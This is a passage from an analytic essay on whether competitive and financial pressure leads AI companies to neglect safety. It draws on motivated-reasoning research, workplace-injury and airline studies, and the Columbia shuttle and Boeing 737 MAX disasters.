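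Yudkowsky and Soares think the purely game-theoretic explanation is overdone, and put more weight on people persuading themselves. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means accepting a conclusion because it is welcome and finding arguments for it afterwards. Their examples include the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who argued that the evidence did not prove cigarettes cause lung cancer, and the engineer Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. They also note that AI researchers now justify their work by saying China would otherwise get there first, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. The new justification is suspicious because the decision came before it, though China's AI industry has also become much stronger since then.

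The supplement adds that people get used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange estimates of catastrophe above 10%. Anaesthetists tolerated a steady death rate for decades, partly because it looked low compared with that of surgery, then cut it about a hundredfold with simple monitoring standards. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many people in the industry accept the arguments about extinction without feeling them. This suspicion is close to the idea of psychological distance and, like that idea, is hard to check from outside.

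Motivated reasoning is a psychological bias, whereas explanations based on sincere belief or selection require no bias in anyone. Unlike tunnelling and present bias, it lowers a manager's estimate of the danger, and commercial pressure can easily create the motive. Evidence of motivated reasoning would therefore support the general claim that pressure distorts developers' judgement, but not the three ideas usually offered to explain how.

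### Four tests

The last of the psychological argument's five premises is that it explains companies' conduct better than incentives or beliefs do. Four questions could help show whether this is true, and the table gives the answer each explanation predicts. Selection has no row of its own because its predictions depend on what the selected people believe.

| Explanation | Does the company neglect cheap precautions too? | Does it drop plans without new information? | Does attention return when pressure eases? | Does it welcome rules that bind everyone? |
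|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race incentive | No | Yes, if nothing bound its rivals | It never left, but precautions increase | Yes |
| Externality without a race | Yes, if they protect only others | No | No change | No |
| Belief that the risk is low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belief that a careful company should lead | No | No | It never left | Yes, if careful companies stay ahead |
| Motivated reasoning | Rarely | Yes, but it finds new reasons | Slowly | In principle, less so as costs become clear |
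| Scarcity | Yes | It forgets them | Yes, quickly | No clear prediction |
| Psychological distance | Rarely | Yes, as the date approaches | No | Yes, if they start much later |
| Present bias | Yes, if they are unpleasant today | Yes | Only if acting becomes easier | Yes, if it knows its own bias |

Neglect of cheap precautions is evidence against a race incentive, but even a cheap precaution may not be worth buying for a selfish company. Suppose both companies in the earlier example are cutting, and one of them can buy a check that costs 1 and takes no time. If the check lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it is worth 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 to the company (the 100 it would lose in a disaster plus its half of the prize), so the company buys it. If the check lowers the chance by only half a point, it is worth 0.75 and the company does without it, although it would have saved the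 world an expected 50. This test therefore works best with precautions that would clearly have been worth more to the company than they cost. They must also use little of whatever the company is short of, since an inexpensive check may still occupy engineers or chips that the company badly needs.

A race can lead a company to drop a plan without new information, which looks like time inconsistency. The two companies have good reason to promise each other full testing, since both do better if both test. But when the time comes to test, each also has good reason to break its promise. Neither has learned anything or changed its preferences, so an outsider who saw only the promise and the release could easily mistake the race for present bias. Without a rival, a present-biased company would still have put off testing, while one that was only racing would have tested.

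Outsiders can also mistake a well-founded change of plan for a broken plan, because companies learn things in private. They are just as likely to make the opposite mistake, because AI changes so fast that a company can always point to some recent development, and a motivated reasoner will sincerely believe that it justified the change. Records from before the decision are more reliable than explanations written afterwards, especially if the company recorded what evidence would change its plan.

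When pressure eases, tunnelling predicts that managers will start to think about things they had overlooked. A race incentive also predicts more precautions, even if managers had overlooked nothing. If all the teams in the Armstrong model know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, a leader whose advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.6 raises its level of safety from 0.2 to 0.6. It already understood the danger, and can now take more precautions without losing its lead. Counting safety tests before and after a launch therefore won't distinguish the two explanations, though minutes and internal messages from the busy period might. Quiet periods also free staff and computing power, and if a security breach stops a launch, the breach itself will make managers pay attention to safety.

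A rule that binds everyone would solve the two companies' problem. Each would gain 15 if both had to test, so each should be willing to pay up to that amount to have the rule enforced. A company that profits at the public's expense and has no rival to fear would resist the same rule. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing alone, according to Axios. In June, Amodei had called for binding regulation modelled on aviation. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

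Companies can also support rules out of another kind of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown, and a company in that position may want to stop others from catching up. A company also gives up nothing by supporting a rule that nobody expects to pass. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that company leaders' fears are real and that they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible (transcript on openparliament.ca).

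The lack of a safety agreement between AI companies can also mislead, because they may still want one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that American antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help.

A company would give the most convincing evidence by supporting a detailed rule, with penalties, that would make it give up an existing lead. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires much less. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so a company could sign it whether it wanted to escape the race or to win it.

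## Financial pressure and safety in ordinary companies

Factories, mines and airlines balanced safety against money long before AI developers did, and many must report their accidents. Their records help show whether pressure affects organisations as it affects individuals. Financial pressure seems to make ordinary workplaces more dangerous, but it is much harder to tell whether managers under pressure overlook safety or knowingly give some of it up.

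### How companies direct attention

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that a firm's behaviour results from how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. What managers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on. Their focus depends on their situation and on the firm's rules, resources and relationships, which determine who hears about what, and at which meeting.

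Suppose an AI company's executives meet every Monday to discuss the next release. Sales figures are always on the agenda, but the safety team reports to a separate committee once a quarter. The executives could be calm and patient and still go a year hardly thinking about long-horizon risk. Moving the safety report to the Monday meeting would increase their attention to that risk without easing the commercial pressure. If they were tunnelling, the move would help less, because they would skim the report and go back to the release.

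Procedures can also make up for individual weaknesses. Jonaityte and Warglien note in *Attention and organizations* that researchers have long interpreted organisations as responses to the limits of human attention. A company can pay someone to think about risks decades away while everyone else works on immediate deadlines. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how much a well-organised company neglects distant risks and understate how much a badly organised one does.

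Ocasio's theory is hard to disprove, because an observer can explain almost any decision afterwards by pointing to whatever the managers had been discussing. It also explains less when managers discuss a risk thoroughly and go ahead anyway.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to serious threats by taking in less information, through fewer channels. Under this theory, control also passes to fewer people, higher up, who fall back on the response they have practised most. An AI company that feared falling behind might leave the release decision to a few executives, stop consulting its safety team and release another model, because that is what it has practised most. But if its most practised response to trouble were to stop and test, threat rigidity theory would predict more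 caution.

Staw and colleagues based their argument entirely on existing research, including mid-century experiments on people under stress. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. It is not yet clear whether a rival's launch is one of those threats.

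### How skipped maintenance creates the next emergency

A company can also get into trouble when it knows exactly what it is neglecting. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as semiconductors, oil and cars, to explain how this happens.

In their model, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on how well the equipment and methods work. Managers who are missing a target can get people to produce for longer, or they can invest in maintenance and better methods. The benefits of investing last longer but may take months or years to appear, so managers usually choose longer hours. Once people have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance. Machines don't break down straight away, so managers get a "grace period" in which output rises and maintenance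 costs fall.

A hypothetical factory has 100 staff hours a week. It spends 80 of them on production, making 10 units an hour, and 20 on maintenance, which is just enough to keep the machines in good condition. Each hour of maintenance that staff skip every week for a month lowers the next month's productivity by 0.5%. The managers then raise the weekly target from 800 units to 900.

| Month | Units per hour | Hours needed to make 900 units | Hours left for maintenance |
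|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 94.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 102.3 | none |

Cutting maintenance works perfectly in the first month. By the third, the factory misses its target even with everyone spending all their time on production. In the fourth, productivity falls to 7.9 units an hour, and 100 hours of production yield about 792 units, fewer than the factory made before the cut.

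A manager at an electronics plant told Repenning and Sterman that "supervisors never had time to make improvements or do preventative maintenance", because they spent all their time keeping the line going. At another company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines, and staff understood that they must keep the machines busy no matter what. In Ocasio's terms, these reviews were a channel from the factory floor to senior management that carried information only about output.

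This trap resembles what happened in the scarcity experiments, where players short of time borrowed it from later rounds. Tunnelling could start the trap, but so could the delay alone, since managers who see output rise after a shortcut may reasonably conclude that it worked. Repenning and Sterman saw the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, though case studies cannot show how common it is elsewhere. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to public systems, including the upkeep of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, whose collapse killed people.

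At an AI company, the trap applies to routine safety work, such as fixing weaknesses that will cause trouble in the next model. Both the trap and the comparison with borrowing apply less well to research on distant catastrophes, because the grace period could outlast the managers' careers.

### What executives say they would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). Of those surveyed, 78% would give up economic value for smoother earnings. If their company looked likely to miss an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value.

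One question came close to an experiment. Executives considered a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, so it was worth doing, but it would reduce the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. The executives estimated how likely their company was to go ahead in four situations.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
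|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% must come from the forecast. This is good evidence that targets affect what executives say they would do, although the choice was hypothetical and only about one in ten of the people approached took part.

The executives mostly described a deliberate trade-off. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged a conflict between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Most thought they were choosing the lesser evil, and Graham and colleagues accepted that they might be right, given how severely the stock market reacts to a small miss. But because people cannot report risks they failed to notice, a survey like this could hardly have detected tunnelling.

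Technology companies were more willing than others to make these sacrifices. For instance, 72% of them would delay a project at a small loss of value, against 53% of other companies. Unprofitable companies were also more willing than profitable ones (71% against 51%). OpenAI is an unprofitable technology company, but it is unlisted, so it has no quarterly forecast to meet.

### Injuries when earnings just meet the forecast

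That survey had no question about whether respondents would cut safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, to test whether earnings pressure affects safety. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces belonging to 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

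Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at other firms, including those that missed their forecasts and those that beat them comfortably. If bad management caused both poor earnings and injuries, the firms that missed should have had the highest injury rates, so the pattern needs another explanation. In the firms near their forecasts, injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts in discretionary spending, which probably included training and supervision.

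The study still cannot prove causation, because firms were not randomly assigned to come close to a forecast. A sudden rush of orders, for example, might have brought in just enough revenue to meet the forecast while also exhausting the workers.

In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel argued that managers and workers lose sight of safety when trying to meet an earnings target. They reported that the pattern was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's compensation costs more, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. They reasoned that the consequences of an injury are harder to overlook in these settings.

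However, the cost of an injury is also higher in these places, so a manager who deliberately weighed the savings from a faster line against the cost of the resulting injuries would be more careful there too. Magelssen (2017), a news article on the study, described managers both as risking workers' health to please investors and as paying too little attention, which are different failings. A firm could test for inattention by reminding some of its managers about injuries just before the end of a quarter, without changing what an injury costs. If injuries fell, inattention would be at least part of the problem.

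### When companies run short of money

An earnings target can put pressure on a company that has plenty of cash. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied companies that were short of cash, combining government injury data with the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year.

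Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so that lasting differences between workplaces, such as dangerous machinery, would not affect the results. Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents had probably not put the firms into debt. Cohn and Wardlaw did not treat this as strong evidence that debt caused injuries, so they looked for events that had changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched workplaces affected by these events with similar unaffected ones and compared the changes in their injury rates.

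| Event | Workplaces it affected most | Estimated effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer when cash rose |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of firms with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more when cash fell |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

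Each test has a weakness. Injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the credit crisis began. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. The tax holiday gives the cleanest comparison, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the result was no longer statistically significant in their simplest analysis. The three tests are more convincing together, because a hidden cause would have to produce the same effect as a cash shortage in three unrelated events.

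The cuts may also have been bad for the companies. Firms with higher injury rates were later worth less, and the difference implied a cost of roughly $99,000 per injury, though Cohn and Wardlaw advised treating that figure with caution. By one of the tests for distinguishing bias from incentives, skipping a precaution that is worth more to the company than it costs suggests bias. But a company that cannot borrow may be unable to afford even a very good investment. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that injuries have long-term costs, but "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid".

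Lenders sometimes leave managers little choice. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) explains that when a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders can threaten to demand immediate repayment. They can use that threat to make the company lay off staff and give remaining workers more to do. Safety may then suffer even if managers have thought about it carefully.

### Two patterns in airline accidents

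Airlines offer a closer comparison to catastrophic risk, because their worst accidents are rare and deadly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

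Good management could make an airline both safe and profitable, so Rose compared each airline with its own average. The estimated effect of profits on accidents became larger and more precise, which supports a causal reading. The effect appeared mainly at smaller airlines. Profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, possibly because those airlines could raise money more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

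Rose thought the results could reflect a shortage of money, concern for reputation, or limited liability, which leaves the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline with little more to lose. She could not distinguish between these explanations, but each could hold even if no one overlooked a danger.

Peter Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most common when an airline's profits were close to its target and less common when they were well above or below it, according to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). In The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), Madsen said that moving 10% away from the target in either direction lowered accident risk by about 7%.

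Madsen explained the peak by suggesting that decision-makers near a target may subconsciously pay less attention to safety, but deliberate calculation could also produce it. A manager just short of a target gains most from cutting a corner, because the saving may be enough to reach it. A manager far below the target would miss it anyway, and one far above it has no need to cut. The executives in Graham and colleagues' study did not quite fit this pattern, since they were still reluctant to approve the project when earnings were hopelessly below the forecast.

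The two airline studies conflict about companies in serious trouble, which should be relatively dangerous if Rose is right and relatively safe if Madsen is. Both could be right, because the studies cover different periods and having low profits is different from missing a target. Neither study describes a large danger to passengers. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* cites research finding that someone who took a domestic flight every day would survive for 36,000 years on average.

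### Why a boom can be dangerous

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* uses American metal mines to test whether companies become safer when business improves, as they would if lack of money were the whole problem. A mine has little control over world metal prices, so short-term price changes work almost like an experiment. A higher price gives a mine more cash for safety, but it also makes stopping production to fix a hazard more expensive.

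Suppose a mine stops for a day for a repair and loses 100 tonnes of output. At a profit of $50 a tonne, the stoppage costs $5,000. If the profit rises to $150 a tonne, the same repair costs $15,000, though the hazard hasn't changed.

In the real mines, higher prices substantially increased injuries and safety violations. When an event increased only a mine's cash, injuries fell. So a shortage of money made mines more dangerous, but in a boom the rising cost of lost production generally mattered more.

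This may be the most useful of these studies for thinking about AI companies, because it separates two commercial pressures that usually occur together, a shortage of money and the cost of lost production. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, so it looks more like a mine in a boom than a factory that cannot pay its debts. Raising more money would make safety work easier to afford, but would not reduce what the company loses by delaying a release. The cost of lost production could explain worse safety without anyone's judgment being biased, although miners who are rushing could also fail to notice hazards.

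### Is short-termism exaggerated?

The best-known sceptics about corporate short-termism are the economist Steven Kaplan and the law professor Mark Roe. Kaplan notes that critics have warned about it for decades. If companies had been neglecting the long term all that time, he argues, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have stayed high. Roe has argued that stock markets often put very high values on companies whose main profits lie far in the future. He also attributes harms such as pollution mainly to companies not having to pay for them, rather than to short horizons.

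AI companies fit Roe's argument well. Investors have kept funding OpenAI despite its heavy losses, which they would probably not do if they cared only about the next quarter.

Graham and colleagues' survey is the most direct reply to Kaplan, since the executives admitted to sacrificing long-term value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal estimated in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies had destroyed more value by trying to meet earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. Kaplan's point holds even so, because companies can waste a great deal of money and still be very profitable overall.

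Companies may also favour short-term results for a long time without suffering for it. *Making the Numbers?* (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) models a company that sometimes cuts long-term investment to meet its targets. If the company's capabilities are above a tipping threshold, the cuts smooth its revenue and do little lasting harm. Below the threshold, the same cuts start a cycle of accelerating decline like the one in the hypothetical factory. In this model, most companies could therefore make such cuts and prosper while a few collapsed, and average profits would still look healthy. A manager cannot easily tell where the threshold is.

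Kaplan's evidence is about harm to companies themselves. If most of the harm from an accident falls on other people, a company can neglect safety and still make high profits, and Roe's diagnosis would be the better one.

Recent studies also link investor attention to better workplace safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang) found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. These companies invested more in safety, and their managers were more likely to discuss it on calls with investors. Zhang's doctoral thesis (2025) reported higher injury rates when shareholders were distracted, especially at companies with weak governance.

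These results may be consistent with Caskey and Ozel's. Managers have a reason to cut corners on safety when they are trying to meet an analyst's forecast for the quarter, and a reason not to when analysts ask about accidents. Outside scrutiny could therefore improve safety at an AI company if investors asked about safety as persistently as they ask about revenue.

### Frequent injuries and rare catastrophes

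Companies see workplace injuries regularly. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees and an injury rate of about 4.1% a year, which implies around 15 injuries a year. A 12% increase would add nearly two a year. After a few years somebody would probably notice the increase, and the company would have paid for at least some of the extra injuries.

Managers get far less feedback about catastrophic risk. Suppose cost-cutting doubles a company's yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Its chance of avoiding one for twenty years falls only from 98% to 96%. Almost every company that made the cuts would still have a clean record, and its managers might conclude that the precautions had been unnecessary.

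Caskey and Ozel found that financial pressure had the smallest effects where injuries cost the firm most. This suggests that pressure makes companies neglect catastrophes more than injuries, because a catastrophe that has never happened has cost the firm nothing so far. Cohn and Wardlaw likewise noted that serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to quantify the benefits of preventing them and justify the spending to investors. However, the fear of disaster can bring strict regulation, which may be why profits made no clear difference to accidents at the largest airlines.

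Catastrophes are so rare that the effect of financial pressure on them is very hard to measure. The airlines in Rose's study averaged one fatal accident every six years, so she relied mainly on fatal and non-fatal accidents combined. For disasters, the only evidence often comes from individual investigations. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. Investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. One case cannot show how often similar decisions cause no harm.

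Counting near misses provides more data. Per million departures in the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample had about three accidents but reported 87 lesser incidents. But companies have much more discretion over what they report as an incident. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines might report more of theirs, so a high count could mean that an airline was dangerous or unusually careful about reporting.

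## Schedule pressure in two disasters: Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA had many near misses to learn from. Debris hit the space shuttle on all 113 of its flights up to early 2003. Much of it was insulating foam from the fuel tank, although the original design required the tank not to shed any. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia and broke its heat shield. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas melted the wing from inside and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gave NASA's organisation and history as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

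NASA does not sell a product, so the pressure on it was political rather than commercial. But it had promised its funders a result by a certain date, much as a company promises investors a product. It also had no rival racing to meet the same goal, which makes Columbia a useful case for studying schedule pressure without competition.

### The February 2004 deadline

A shuttle was due to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, completing the core of the American part. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the date was realistic when managers set it in 2001, and they assumed they could move it if they had to.

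By late summer 2002, delays had used up much of the spare time in the schedule, but the date stayed the same, so NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Each month the shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA, and more than half of their slides typically covered how many spare days were left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. Employees found it funny because they thought the date was impossible.

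In December the managers expected Node 2 to launch one to two months late, but they kept the target date. They planned work over the holidays, arranged a third shift and dropped or postponed some tests. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's flight. The board thought managers were either "willing to delay recertification or were too busy to notice" that the deadlines had passed. The first would be a deliberate trade-off and the second tunnelling, and the board did not determine which it was in its seven-month investigation.

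Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of their staff said there was, and the board believed the staff. The slides, schedules and screensaver are good evidence that the staff were right. The effect on decisions about foam is an inference. The board wrote in one passage that the commitment to the date had influenced many decisions before the launch, but its formal finding was only that the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions". One worker suspected that the influence was subconscious, which no investigator could have observed.

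### How foam strikes became routine

NASA's rules required any problem recorded as an "in-flight anomaly" to be solved or proved harmless before the next launch. In 1983, foam first came off the part of the tank that later doomed Columbia. NASA recorded an anomaly, repaired the shuttle and closed the case, but the paperwork did not mention fixing the cause. After another loss in 1992, one office classed the damage as an "accepted flight risk", while another judged that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers gradually came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem.

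In October 2002 a piece of about 240 cubic inches broke off from the same place and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling it an anomaly. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, the first time they had treated a known loss of this kind so lightly. The answer was due in December, after the next launch, and managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

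At the review before that next launch, the tank project's manager argued in slides that the tank was safe to fly, partly because foam had never caused dangerous damage. Two supporting claims about the design being unchanged were wrong. The headquarters safety office put the chance of avoiding another such foam loss at 99%. The board later found that foam came off this area on about one flight in ten. Over ten flights, the chance of at least one more loss is about 10% if the risk per flight is 1%, and about 65% if it is 10%.

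The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch in 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber seals should have closed. Engineers had seen the seals erode on earlier flights. The design allowed for no erosion, but each safe return made a little erosion seem more acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, objected that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong".

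Feynman also described how, when engineers can't work fast enough to meet both the launch dates and the original safety criteria, people adjust the criteria, often with arguments that sound logical, so they can still certify the flight on time.

In normalisation, unlike in tunnelling, people notice the warning, discuss it, write it down and reclassify it as acceptable. Reminding NASA's managers about foam would have achieved little, since they already had slides about it. Normalisation also takes time, because it depends on a series of warnings that aren't followed by harm, whereas tunnelling can make someone miss a danger the first time it appears.

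A series of harmless warnings is a reason to worry somewhat less, but people can become too confident too soon. Foam is known to have come off this part of the tank six times before Columbia's last flight. NASA noticed two of those losses only when the board asked it to recheck its film. Even if each loss had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle, there was about a 53% chance that all six would be harmless. The slides cited 112 flights without dangerous damage, but a flight on which no large piece came off was little evidence of what a large piece could do.

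NASA also had a serious warning in 1988, when debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a heat-shield tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath, and the commander later told the board that the heat might have burned through without it. Mission control had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no such arm in 2003, and nobody asked its crew to look for damage by other means.

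The Node 2 deadline cannot have been what started managers treating foam loss as normal, since that was well under way in 1992. The deadline is a more plausible cause of the decision in October 2002, when managers broke with their own practice while the schedule was slipping. But they had another reason not to delay, because astronauts on the station were close to the agreed limit of 180 days in orbit.

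### Three requests for images

The day after Columbia's launch, NASA's photo analysts saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. The strike was larger than any they had seen, but no camera showed exactly where the foam had hit. Their chair asked the same day for military images of the wing. Four days later, a manager at the main contractor made a similar inquiry, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led the damage assessment team, emailed his superiors to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

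The next morning, a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request to the military within 90 minutes of it being made. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, and none of them did. She did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

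According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the images showed damage. She also worried that turning the shuttle would take time from the mission's experiments. Nobody looked into what the images would cost, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good they would be. NASA later calculated that Atlantis could have been ready to launch by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of supplies to clean their air. The rescue would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem and left almost no room for error, but the board considered it feasible.

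During the flight, Ham reread the argument about foam that managers had accepted in October and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". But most of her questions were about the next mission, because a serious foam problem could delay its launch. This is the closest thing to tunnelling in the record, since she treated a possible threat to the crew largely as a threat to the schedule.

She also asked whether foam could do dangerous damage. One colleague replied that the programme had never been able to rule out a catastrophe. A tile specialist expected only a small gouge, and managers relied on his opinion without seeking others. Their reliance on him could have been motivated reasoning or ordinary trust in an expert who agreed with what they already thought.

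The engineers' analysis was also weak. They used a computer model called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They reported no danger to the flight, though they still wanted the images. In effect, managers were asking them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe without the evidence they needed. The mission managers discussed the strike for about three minutes, and the official record of the meeting omitted the discussion.

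### A technical authority without a deadline

The board warned that replacing the managers would not solve NASA's problems. One of its main recommendations was to create an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant exemptions from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

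At the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's safety offices, so the safety staff depended on funding from the people they were supposed to check. The commission on Challenger had called for an independent safety office in 1986. NASA set one up but did not give its head direct authority over safety staff across the agency.

In October 2002, an independent authority with no Node 2 date to protect could have declared the foam loss an anomaly and stopped launches until somebody resolved it. But independence removes only one cause of normalisation. Engineers who have watched foam fall off harmlessly for twenty years may get used to it whoever pays them. At the October review, NASA's head of safety did scrutinise the argument for flying, and the participants then agreed to call foam an "accepted risk".

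### The 737 MAX

Boeing did have a rival, Airbus, which launched the A320neo in December 2010. The A320neo used much less fuel than existing aircraft of its size. In response, Boeing decided in 2011 to put new engines on its 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

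The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the control that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, MCAS forced the nose of the same aircraft down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

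Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training. This would save airlines money and help Boeing sell the aircraft. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training. It therefore had good reason to make MCAS seem minor. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, later agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

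Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with MCAS still relying on a single sensor.

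After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and airlines were still using the old software when the second aircraft crashed.

Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The records are strong evidence of what Boeing designed and what it wanted to avoid. They are weaker evidence that competition from Airbus caused those choices, because airlines would have liked cheaper training even if the A320neo had never existed. The committee also investigated production pressure at Boeing's factory, but the rush there in 2018 came after the FAA had certified MCAS, so it cannot explain the design.

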